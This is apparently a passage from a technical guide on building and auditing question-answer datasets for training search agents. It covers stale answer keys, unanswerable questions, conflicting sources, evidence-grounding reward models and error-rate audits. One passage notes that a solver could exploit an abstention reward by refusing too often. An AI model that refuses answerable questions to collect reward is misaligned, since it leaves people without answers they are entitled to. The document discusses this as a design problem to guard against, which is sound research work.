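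A much larger collection doesn't necessarily supply the missing evidence. ClimbMix is about 5,500 times the size of the BrowseComp-Plus collection, and nobody selected its documents to fit the questions. Only 80 of the 830 questions could be kept when ClimbMix replaced the original collection, and 43 of those needed some change to the question or answer. Part of the loss came from strict rules that required support for every clue. The search also used only BM25, which may have missed relevant documents in ClimbMix.

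Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues combine the two settings. Their agents can search the live web for possible rival answers, but only documents in the fixed collection count as evidence. This widens the search while keeping the final decision repeatable. However, it also rejects questions when the agents find a possible rival on the web and the collection lacks the evidence to determine whether it fits.

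A cheaper snapshot stores search results instead of a whole collection. In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) generated questions about images that require web searches to answer, and saved the results their search tools returned. During training, a program matched each new query to the most similar saved one and returned its results, or an error if nothing was similar enough. Across six test sets, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6% before training, 46.3% after training on saved results and 48.7% after training with live tools. Saved results gave about four-fifths of the improvement from live tools, without search fees. But similar queries can need different answers, so a search for the 2019 Booker shortlist could return the saved results for 2018.

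### A key that was right in 2018

Old snapshots remain in use for years. Search Self-play trains on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and *CORE* (2026) tests search agents on a copy dated 1 November 2023. Suppose a system writes the Atwood question from the 2018 copy. The page lists five shortlisted novels, so the question is answerable and the key "five" is supported and unique. The key is also true in 2018.

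A solver that searches today's web should answer six. If six of its eight attempts do so and the other two stop at an older page and answer five, matching the outdated key, the average reward is 0.25. Before any division by the standard deviation, each outdated answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each correct one gets −0.25, which trains the solver to prefer old pages.

Difficulty filters make this worse. A pass rate of 25% makes the question look usefully hard. The closed-book test also keeps the question, because a model that has memorized the current answer outputs "six", which doesn't match the key.

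Adding a date to the question works better than restricting the solver to the 2018 copy, which only partly solves the problem because the solver may have learned about the 2019 shortlist during its original training.

| Solver | Answer to the undated question | Answer for shortlists up to the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the 2018 copy and knows nothing later | Five, rewarded | Five, rewarded |
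| Searches the 2018 copy but remembers 2019 | Six, not rewarded | Five, rewarded |
| Searches today's web | Six, not rewarded | Five, rewarded |

### Keeping keys up to date

Adding a date to a question takes little effort, but the evidence has to cover that date. A page from 2015 can't support a count up to the end of 2018. Later editing can also remove the date. One step in MTA-Agent deletes years and dates that aren't needed to make the answer unique. In 2018, "up to the end of 2018" would have looked unnecessary, because only one answer was possible then. A rule for shortening questions should therefore preserve any date the key needs to stay correct when the facts change.

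Peng and colleagues also test whether an answer is likely to change. Their instructions for writing questions list ones like "Who is the current CEO?" as questions to avoid, and a verifier later judges whether the answer is "stable over time". Stability is one of five criteria, and they don't report how many questions it removed or how often the verifier judged it correctly. Human reviewers found 89.4% of the answers to individual steps correct, but they checked them against the pages the system had used, which wouldn't show a later change.

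A stability test requires predicting whether an answer will change, and some facts look settled for decades before they do. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found a dataset from May 2023 that still gives China as the most populous country, although the answer is now India. *LiveBrowseComp* uses a shorter prediction period, removing questions whose answers might change within 90 days, such as those about box-office totals and league standings. Either test also shifts a dataset towards settled history, so a solver gets less practice with current information.

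Answer keys for questions about changing facts need regular rechecking. Jiang and colleagues classified 10.2% of the questions in their version of Natural Questions as time-sensitive, meaning their factual answers can change. They then used a system of search engines and language models to look these questions up again. By July 2025, six years after the dataset's release, 24.2% of the time-sensitive keys no longer matched the current answers, or about 2.5% of the whole dataset.

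The true share of outdated keys is probably lower. Reviewers checked a sample of 105 answers and found that the automatic system was right 89.5% of the time. If its wrong answers usually disagree with the key, about a tenth of the unchanged keys would look outdated, and the true share would be closer to 15%. Some disagreements could also come from keys that were wrong from the start.

At this error rate, rechecking all 7,830 questions in the dataset would produce about 820 wrong answers. Roughly 800 of the questions are time-sensitive, and only about 190 of those have keys that seem outdated. It is better to recheck only the time-sensitive questions and have someone confirm each change before replacing a key.

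A recheck also has to retrieve new pages. Jiang and colleagues tested a small model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that come with passages. Without the passages, the model's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the stored keys, but with the passages, they matched the stored keys 12.2 points more often than current facts. A verifier that rereads the original evidence will likewise tend to confirm an outdated key.

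When a search finds nothing, the cheapest next step is to try again with different wording or another search engine. In BrowseComp-Plus, switching GPT-5 from BM25 to a neural retriever raised the share of supporting documents it found from 62% to 79%. The neural retriever run cost $361 for 830 questions at 2025 prices, or about 43 cents each, so repeating the search for 20,000 questions would have cost roughly $8,700. Retrying only the failed searches would cost much less, but it won't help if the collection doesn't contain the needed document.

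### Questions that have no answer

A developer can also leave out the evidence deliberately, so that the right response is to abstain. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from 2018, made this approach well known. It added more than 50,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable but that can't be answered from the accompanying paragraph. *Question's Gambit* (2026) uses a newer test, MultiHop-RAG, in which some questions can't be answered from a fixed set of 609 news articles.

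Ordinary RLVR discourages abstaining. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess can only help. If a wrong answer instead costs *c*, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, then a solver with probability *p* of being right should answer only when

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of 1, the solver should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%.

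Recent methods use similar rewards. *Harnessing RLHF for Robust Unanswerability Recognition and Trustworthy Response Generation in LLMs* (2025) rewards a model for giving a fixed refusal to an unanswerable question and penalizes an invented answer. A solver could exploit this reward by refusing too often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tries to prevent this by starting with about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. It also requires the model to follow a refusal with a clarifying question or a note of what information is missing, which gives a checker something more specific to judge than "I don't know".

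The results so far are mixed. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) found no consistent gains from changing the reinforcement learning of a 14-billion-parameter model. Training a separate component to decide which of the model's answers to give worked better. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of questions the system answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and its error rate on those questions fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Terven and colleagues say that reliable abstention across datasets remains unsolved.

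Some kinds of unanswerable question are harder to recognize than others. *TIAR* (2026) reports that, among questions it should have declined, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with R-Tuning, an earlier method, abstained on 95.7% of those whose answer nobody knows, 66.1% of those involving outdated facts, and 45.6% of those with a false premise. Training a solver to decline one kind may therefore not prepare it for another.

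All these methods need correct labels, and "unanswerable" is a difficult label to verify. Suppose a question is mislabeled this way, and abstaining earns 1 while answering earns −1. If seven attempts abstain and one finds the real answer, the average is 0.75. The attempt that found the answer gets an advantage of −1.75 and the others get +0.25 each, so training discourages the most thorough search.

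A person can check a SQuAD 2.0 label by reading one paragraph. Reading 609 articles takes much longer but is still possible. Nobody can read 553 million documents, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge that their searches can't rule out candidates they haven't seen.

Removing a question's known supporting documents makes it unanswerable only if the list of those documents is nearly complete. BrowseComp-Plus has an average of 6.1 supporting documents per question. For the 80 questions that remained after the move to ClimbMix, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found an average of 143 documents, including copies, that support at least one step. Deleting six would often leave enough evidence to find the answer. A solver may also remember the answer without any documents, and its correct answer would then be marked wrong.

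A question is easier to verify as unanswerable if a document rules out an answer. A complete official register can show that a town has no library by a particular architect, and a report that fire destroyed the Alderby library before it opened shows that the library has no opening year. If the only evidence is a failed search, "no answer found in this collection" is a more accurate label, stored with the snapshot's date and the queries. Solvers should then be rewarded for abstaining only if they search the same collection.

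## When sources contradict or copy one another

A search can also return two pages that answer the same question differently. If one page gives 1931 as the year the Alderby library opened and another gives 1913, both years have support, but at most one is correct. Counting the pages on each side may not show which year is correct, because several pages may have copied the same mistake.

### Real and apparent contradictions

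Two pages contradict each other only if they give incompatible facts about the same thing, at the same time and under the same definition. Making the question more precise removes most other differences. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues collected real contradictions by searching Wikipedia for conflicting statements. The examples of Costa, the subway fare and Browning are theirs, and the others are invented.

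| Cause | What the two pages give | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Real contradiction | The architect Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936; his birth date is in February 1902, so he turned 34 that year | No rewording helps, because one page is wrong |
| Definition | A library opened in 1931, when it first lent books; it opened in 1932, when the mayor held a ceremony | Ask when it first lent books |
| Date | The library has 12,000 books; it has 30,000, according to a page written decades later | Ask for the number at the end of 1931 |
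| Unit | A park covers 12 acres; it covers 4.9 hectares | Ask for the area in hectares, to one decimal place |
| Rounding | New York's 5-cent subway fare of 1904 equals $2 in 2023 money; it equals $1.70 | Ask for the nearest dollar |
| Namesake | Jonathan Browning's birth year is 1859; it is 1805 | Ask about the half-brother of the gunmaker John Browning |

The two Brownings were father and son, and both had links to the gun trade, so a checker that compared only names and occupations would still confuse them. A difference in notation needs no rewording, because the key can store one form as an alias of the other. For example, Wikipedia gives the formula of the mineral chrysoberyl as both Al₂BeO₄ and BeAl₂O₄.

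### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. Their search agent, CLAIRE, looked for passages that contradicted each fact and flagged 44 of the facts. People confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The 3.3% is a lower bound, because the agent may have missed other contradictions.

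The same method found contradictions in Wikipedia that affect two existing datasets. AmbigQA's questions are supposed to have a unique answer in Wikipedia, but 4.0% of its examples conflict with something else in the same copy of Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a set of labeled claims, "Supports" means that Wikipedia supports the claim. Wikipedia also contains evidence against 7.3% of the claims with that label, so the label depended on which page an annotator found.

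Questions that combine several facts are more likely to include a contradicted one. If contradictions affect facts independently at the rate in the random sample, about one in eight questions built on four Wikipedia facts includes a contradicted fact. The rate is probably higher on the open web, since nobody edits its pages to agree with one another.

Semnani and colleagues also built a collection of 331 confirmed contradictions, mostly from prominent articles. Of these, 54.7% involved numbers, and 23.0% involved a difference of one unit, often a year. A developer using a judging model that accepts "very close" numbers, like the one in Search Self-play, could miss these. Contradictions were more common in history than in mathematics. The rates by subject are all above the overall 3.3%, so they probably count flagged facts rather than confirmed ones.

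### Looking for opposing evidence

A verifier that reads only the question writer's documents can't detect a contradiction with a page the writer never opened. When a question asks for a year, the writer can stop searching as soon as it finds one, so it has little reason to look for pages that disagree. If the writer started from the answer, its searches will also favour pages that contain that answer.

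One FEVEROUS claim concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year of his birth. A checker that stops at the first supporting passage will miss the conflicting date in the table.

A checker looking for opposing evidence keeps searching after it finds support, and leaves the key's answer out of its queries. If the key says 1931, a search for "Marsh Street Library 1931" favours sources that give that year, while "Marsh Street Library history" could bring up 1931 or another year. The checker is looking for another opening year for the same library, not for a second library as an attacker would.

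Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the CLAIRE agent than with their usual search tools. The agent was less impressive by itself. On 478 test facts, 41% of which had confirmed contradictions, it classified 69.3% correctly. Labelling every fact consistent would have scored 59.0%, and a simpler system that searched once and read 20 passages scored 69.0%. The test facts were hard cases, and the agent used GPT-4o, so current models should do better. But people rejected 21 of the 44 flags in the random Wikipedia sample, so a flag should prompt a closer look, not an automatic change to the key.

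### Which document a model believes

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. The hardest 111, called Seal-0, are questions that several older models failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 with search answered 43.2% of Seal-0 correctly.

Later agents have done better, and size has mattered less than training and set-up. Chen and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter agent, Bathys, scored 61.3%, compared with 28.8% for its starting model. Pang and colleagues' agent, which is the same size, scored 50.0%, compared with 42.3% for GPT-5.2. *Seer* (2026), which adds separate models to predict and rate an agent's possible next steps, raised the score of a 397-billion-parameter model from 31.5% to 40.5%. The questions and answers are public, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge they can't stop agents from finding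 them. Pang and colleagues block web pages known to host test answers, which makes their score easier to trust.

Conflicting sources are only part of what makes SealQA's questions hard. Given only the document with the right answer, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of the 254 questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 49.2%. OpenAI's o3 did slightly better when the search results conflicted (34.7%) than when they contained no correct answer (30.0%). SealQA therefore measures reading and reasoning as much as choosing between sources.

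Pham and colleagues show that retrieved documents can override a model's correct memory. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of the questions correctly without searching and 11.0% with search results in its prompt, although a separate comparison in the paper gives a smaller fall, from 19.3% to 15.4%. On questions whose answers never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. In earlier studies that the paper summarizes, models also tended to favour evidence that agreed with their memory, especially on common knowledge, though a coherent, convincing document could still change their answers.

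Repetition can outweigh the quality of a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that differed in one fact about a fictional person, building or event, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Eleven of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when a social media table appeared twice and the government table once, every model favoured the social media version.

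Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim shifted models' preferences far more than crediting it to more people. Two copies from different users shifted preferences by an average of 33.9 points, and two copies from the same user shifted them by 30.0, while a single table credited to both users shifted them by only 6.2. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model and instructing it to consider the sources reduced the effect by up to 79.2%. The study measured answer probabilities without letting the models reason first, so a verifier that writes out its reasoning might be less susceptible.

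Newer models differ widely in how much weight they give to the better source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree about which of two things happened. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. If those records are a fair guide, the first source is right seven times in eight when the two sources disagree. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the records and measured how far each model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better record.

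| Model | Identified the better source | Shift towards it after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Asking a verifier which source is more reliable is therefore a poor test of whether it will rely on that source. The instructions can make a large difference. For Qwen3.5-27B, the shift was 1.0 point with the original text, 25.6 points when the prompt restated the relevant facts about the sources, and 64.4 points when it organized those facts and added a rule for weighing them. A smaller, 9-billion-parameter model barely responded to the sources' records in any version.

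### When several pages count as one source

Suppose three pages give 1913 and one gives 1931, those are the only possible years, and each page has an 80% chance of being right. If all four writers checked the year independently, the odds favour 1913 by 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the three pages copied 1913 from one town guide, they provide only as much evidence as the guide, so the odds are even and would stay even if ten more pages copied it.

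*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence root" for the original source of a page's information. Two newspapers that print the same press release share a root, while two reporters' firsthand accounts of a library's opening have separate roots, even though they describe the same event. A page that summarizes other reports has no root of its own. Identical wording, the same unusual figures and phrases such as "according to the company" suggest copying. Finding a claim on separate websites is weak evidence that the sources are independent. So is finding it through separate searches by several verifiers, because those searches can all lead to copies of one page.

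Models can use information about where a report came from when they have it. In the scenarios from Zhang and colleagues, repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report changed them by 5.7. Giving the second speaker separate evidence changed them by a further 58.7 points, compared with 75.0 for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol. But those scenarios state where each report came from, and web pages often don't.

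### An audit of answers that had already passed

Zhao and colleagues tested how well an answer uses all the documents a search returned. A judging model goes through up to six layers of checks, stops at the first failure, and labels the answer with that layer's number. An answer that passes every layer is labeled 7.

They applied the test to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. All had already passed the service's own question-answering verifier.

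| Layer | What the answer has to do | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a retrieved document on the right subject for a main claim | 23 |
| 2 | Support the claim with at least two cited documents | 4 |
| 3 | Draw that support from at least two evidence roots | 85 |
| 4 | Recognize any real conflict among the documents | 32 |
| 5, if the documents agree | Claim neither more nor less than they support | 9 |
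| 5, if they conflict | State which source supports which position | 16 |
| 6 | Give proper weight to authority, date and consistency | 2 |
| None | – | 85 |

The first three layers stopped 112 answers (43.8%), 85 of them because their support wasn't independent. A check that only counted citations would have treated those 85, a third of all the answers, as corroborated. Of the 54 answers that reached the fourth layer with conflicting documents, 32 didn't mention the conflict.

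An answer that failed may still be correct, because the test measures how an answer relates to the retrieved documents, not whether it is true. Zhao and colleagues intend it to be used alongside an answer check. The sample is mainly Chinese and comes from one service, so the rate may differ elsewhere. The second and third layers are too strict to use as automatic filters for answer keys. A key based on a complete official register would fail because it has only one evidence root, even though the register might be more reliable than ten news articles.

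### Training a model to judge the evidence

Zhao and colleagues trained small reward models for the job because running the whole test with a large model on every training attempt would be expensive. Ordinary answers gave the small models too little to learn from, because few reached the later layers. So the team took real questions and search results, added documents where a case needed a conflict or an independent source, and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen layer or pass every layer.

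At first, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and short length found 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms. A model could therefore have learned to recognize these documents instead of judging the evidence. Zhao and colleagues then matched the style of the added documents to that of the surrounding ones, placed them at random positions and added the same number of documents to every case. After these changes, the rule found none of them.

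The test set has 1,160 cases, checked by three large models and human experts. Separate cases provided 17,477 training examples, each covering one layer. The reward models first learned from a larger model's written judgments, then trained with GRPO on the correct verdicts. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's share of exactly correct labels from 38.3% to 83.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter model reached 83.3%. The best untrained model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 86.6%, but it has 80 times as many parameters as the smaller reward model and wrote 6.4 times as much text per judgment. Training on constructed cases beat training on ordinary answers by 12.6 points for the smaller model and 20.2 for the larger one. The test cases were constructed the same way as the training cases, which may favour the trained models.

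Zhao and colleagues then used the smaller reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote answers from fixed search results. The reward was (label − 1) ÷ 6. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the answers to 512 questions, and the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The next table uses the published counts to show where the improvement came from. For each layer, it gives the share of answers that failed, out of those that reached it.

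| Layer | Failed before training | Failed after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 4% |
| 2 | 13% | 1% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 39% | 35% |
| 5 or 6 | 74% | 76% |

The model mostly learned to cite at least two documents. It improved a little at using independent sources and recognizing conflicts, but it didn't get better at handling evidence in the answers that reached the last layers. That comparison is slightly unfair to the trained model, because answers that used to fail early now reach the later layers, and some of those may be harder cases. The model was also limited by the fixed search results, since it couldn't search for more. When all the support in those results comes from one original source, no honest answer can pass the third layer.

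### What to do with a disputed key

If rewording doesn't resolve a contradiction, the next step is to look for the original record, such as a newspaper report from the week the library opened. The record may show which page is wrong, and the developer can then correct or keep the key. If no such record turns up, the developer has four main options.

| Policy | Effect on the library question | Main cost |
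|---|---|---|
| Drop the question | It never reaches the solver | Sound questions go too, especially in subjects with many disputes |
| Attribute the answer | "According to the town guide, in which year did the library open?" | The solver practises finding a statement, not judging it |
| Accept several answers | Both 1931 and 1913 earn the reward | The solver earns a reward for a false answer |
| Report the dispute | The solver has to give both years and their sources | Grading is slower and less reliable |

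Dropping questions is the simplest policy, but dropping every flagged one loses many. If each question depends on four independent facts, and facts are flagged at the rate in the Wikipedia sample, the system would drop about 23% of questions, compared with 12.5% if people confirmed each contradiction first. Dropping disputed questions also removes examples that a solver could use to learn to handle conflicting evidence.

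If a question asks what a source says, its key only has to match that source. When the question asks what year a guide gives for a library's opening, "1913" is correct if the guide gives that year, even if the library opened in another. The question has to identify the edition, since a later one may correct the mistake, and the solver needs access to that edition. Naming the guide also makes a search question easier, because it tells the solver where to look.

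Accepting several answers works when more than one is correct, as with the additional answers in *A²Search*, but in a real contradiction only one can be correct. In the earlier example, three attempts answer 1931, one answers 1913 and four give other years. If both 1931 and 1913 count as correct, the four attempts that gave them each get an advantage of +0.5 before any division by the standard deviation, so training encourages the false year as strongly as the true one. If every attempt gives one of the two years, all the advantages are zero and the solver learns nothing from the question.

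Teaching the solver to report the dispute comes closest to what a reader would want, but it takes the most compute. Exact matching can't be used to judge whether an answer describes both positions fairly. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 200 training steps needed about 300,000 calls to the reward model, which used a fifth of the hardware. The solver also has to be able to find both sides, so the collection must contain the conflicting pages.

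Many models would need this training. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their conflicting tables, most of the 13 models gave it little weight. But rewarding a solver for reporting disputes could teach it to present every answer as contested. The fifth layer in the test by Zhao and colleagues guards against this by failing answers that add needless doubt when the sources agree. The sixth accepts an answer that leaves the conflict open if it explains what evidence is missing.

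Dropping unresolved questions is probably the best default for most training sets. When a particular document matters, such as a company's annual report, the question can be kept and its answer attributed to that document. A smaller set of disputed questions can teach the solver to report conflicts, provided that people have confirmed each dispute and the set also includes similar questions on which the sources agree.

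## Auditing the finished dataset and estimating what its errors cost

A finished dataset still contains the wrong keys that every automatic check missed. To estimate how many there are, people have to examine a sample, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how they choose and judge that sample.

### How to run an audit

For a dataset of 20,000 accepted questions, an audit could go as follows.

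1. A program draws questions at random within each subject and level of difficulty, taking extra ones from groups where errors seem likely.
2. Two annotators separately answer each question with a search engine, without seeing the key or the stored evidence.
3. They read the stored evidence, still without the key, and revise their answers if they want to.
4. They see the key and judge it right, wrong or unresolved, recording the type of any error.
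5. A third annotator settles disagreements.
6. The annotators do the same for a sample of rejected questions, mixed in so that nobody knows which ones the filters rejected.

An audit that oversamples one group has to weight its results. Suppose a dataset has 16,000 ordinary questions and 4,000 hard ones, and the annotators check 300 of each. If they find 15 wrong keys among the ordinary questions and 60 among the hard ones, 12.5% of the sampled keys are wrong. But hard questions make up only a fifth of the dataset, so the estimated error rate for the whole dataset is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%.

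Annotators answer each question before seeing its key because a plausible key is easy to agree with. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Alice AI team at the Russian company Yandex, describes this method for test questions in medicine and law. A second expert answers each question without seeing the author's answer, and a third reviews any disagreement. The process corrected about 20% of the original annotations, often because the question was ambiguous or left out a condition.

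Hard questions take a long time to answer blind, without seeing the key. In *REDSearcher*, annotators with 30 minutes to search solved only 47% of the questions, so a blind attempt alone would leave about half the keys unjudged. Letting annotators read the evidence before they see the key gives them a second chance to answer independently.

Recording the type of error shows what to repair. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 categories: five for the question, four for the answer and ten for the reasoning behind it. It classes a missing condition as a question error and an incomplete answer as an answer error. For questions built from documents, the record should also show whether the evidence supports the key and whether the annotator found another answer that fits.

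Annotators make mistakes too. If 5% of the keys are wrong, and annotators catch 80% of those but also flag 5% of the good ones, they flag 8.75% of the sample, nearly twice the true rate. A developer can measure both kinds of mistake by adding questions whose keys are known to be right and others with deliberately altered keys, and then correct the estimate:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

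Here, that gives (8.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 5%.

The sample of rejected questions is used to estimate how many sound questions the filters discard. Suppose a system rejected 20,000 of its 40,000 candidates. If 8% of the accepted questions are faulty and 35% of the rejected ones are sound, the filters removed 89% of the faulty questions but also discarded 7,000 sound ones, or 28% of all the sound questions. ORBIT's developers recovered 210 pairs from their rejects, which proves that filters can discard sound questions, but estimating the rate requires a random sample.

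### What published audits asked

The developers of several datasets report human audits, but their annotators answered different questions. For comparison, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, generated programming tasks with model solutions and tests, and set each test's expected output by a vote among several candidate solutions.

| Audit | Sample | Judges | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
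| *REDSearcher* | 500 | University-level annotators | Whether the question is consistent and the evidence sufficient | Over 85% passed |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | The developers | Whether the answer clearly fails to match the question | Fewer than 10% failed |
| Cattaneo and colleagues | 150, stratified by the structure of the supporting facts | Two independent annotators per question | Fluency, clarity and match with the formal query | About 92% had at most minor issues in fluency, with similar results for the other two |
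| Wu and colleagues | 150, at random | Human reviewers | Whether the task is well defined, and whether its solution and test outputs are correct | 90.0%, 87.3% and 87.3% passed |

These results can't be ranked against each other. Checking for a "clear mismatch" is a narrow test, which a question with a second valid answer could easily pass. The annotators for Cattaneo and colleagues compared each question's wording with its query, which would not reveal a false fact in Wikidata. Their scoring rule was strict, however, since a question counted as good only if both annotators rated it good. No question was rated a serious concern by both.

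The error rate also depends on whether it counts tests or solutions. When Wu and colleagues tried their method on 500 existing tasks with known tests, the chosen solutions failed 7.85% of the individual tests, but 15% of the solutions failed at least one.

Cattaneo and colleagues cite an estimate that only 30–60% of the questions in three older, widely used knowledge-graph datasets are factually correct. A generated dataset with an error rate of 10–15% could therefore be more accurate than the one it replaces.

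### How little 100 questions can settle

If exactly 85% of the 500 questions in the *REDSearcher* audit passed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 12.1% to 18.4%. Zhu and colleagues report only that fewer than 10 of their 100 questions failed. If nine did, the interval runs from 4.8% to 16.2%, which in a dataset of 20,000 would mean about 960 to 3,240 faulty questions. The two intervals overlap, so the audits wouldn't show which dataset is cleaner even if the annotators had applied the same standard.

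An audit that finds no errors in 100 questions is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a sample of 100 still has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. Comparing two versions of a dataset takes larger samples. Suppose a stricter check cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%. Audits of 100 questions before and after would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 430 questions in each audit.

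Reading 100 or 150 questions can be very useful for finding out what goes wrong. Wu and colleagues traced 94% of the wrong test outputs to tasks that asked for a function without specifying what the program should read and print. The generated tests for these tasks expected an empty output. A simple filter now removes them. If it catches all of them and nothing else, the sample would have about one faulty task in 132, but with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as 4%. A fair estimate would require a new sample drawn after filtering.

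### Checking existing keys against the literature

Retrieved evidence can also test keys that people wrote. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions that subject experts wrote to be among the hardest AI systems face. A question reached reviewers only if several leading models' answers were marked wrong. As with pass rates, that selects for wrong keys. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If just 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those got through, 16% of the questions sent for review would have had wrong keys. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if it would take more than five minutes.

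FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science, used AI analysis and human review to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published papers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it by then, and each lasted a fraction of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas and that published figures for the noble gases on Earth leave it out.

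A key that conflicts with a published paper may still be right, because the paper may be mistaken or the search may have missed a better one. Phan and colleagues note in their reply that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer and that the other reviewers had missed. In their review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, several experts considered each question and disagreed with about 18% of the keys. The figure would be 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from the rule for combining judgments.

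Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public dataset, based on two rounds of audits on samples of the questions. They used the first round to identify common faults, then removed or revised similar questions before the second. An error rate of 15% is still high for a test that developers use to compare models whose scores differ by a few points.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba later reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several leading models attempted the question eight times, and another group of experts made the decision. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the faulty questions that seemed fixable.

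| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The middle row may include questions that needed revision only for their wording, so it isn't the share of wrong keys. For more than a quarter of the questions (last row), the experts couldn't settle whether the question and answer were valid, so an audit needs an "unresolved" category.

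Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised dataset, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or key had been wrong. If those questions account for nearly all of the overall gain, they make up roughly a fifth to a third of the dataset. However, the experts saw the models' answers while deciding which keys to change, so some of the gain could come from experts accepting an error that the models share. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the new keys are right.

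### Experiments with wrong keys

A dataset's error rate matters for training only to the extent that wrong keys change what the solver learns, and one well-known experiment suggests that they change it very little. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. The table shows the gain from each on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

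| Basis of the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct keys | 29.1 |
| Only wrong keys | 24.1 |
| Chance, regardless of the answer | 21.4 |

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B can't have learned any from it. Shao and colleagues conclude that training brought out a habit the model already had. It often reasons by writing code, and its answers are more accurate when it does, even though it can't run the code. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. The researchers attribute this to clipping, a limit on the size of each update that can favour whatever the model already tends to do. Llama and OLMo models, which lack the habit, mostly gained nothing from the same rewards.

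*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen's training data evidently included many of the problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which couldn't have been in that data, Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct.

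*Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) challenges the claim that a model can learn almost as well from wrong keys. The supposedly wrong keys in such experiments included correct ones. After the researchers removed the correct keys, training on the wrong ones gave mathematics results 8–10% worse than training on clean data, and algorithm changes meant to resist noise did no better than basic GRPO. On a task of writing database queries, real annotation mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

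A few correct keys can have a large influence on training because the solver rarely matches wrong keys, so most of them have no effect. Suppose 16% of the keys in a set presumed wrong are actually right. If the solver matches a right key on 40% of its attempts and a wrong key on 2%, about 79% of the rewarded attempts are correct, so the solver learns mainly from correct answers.

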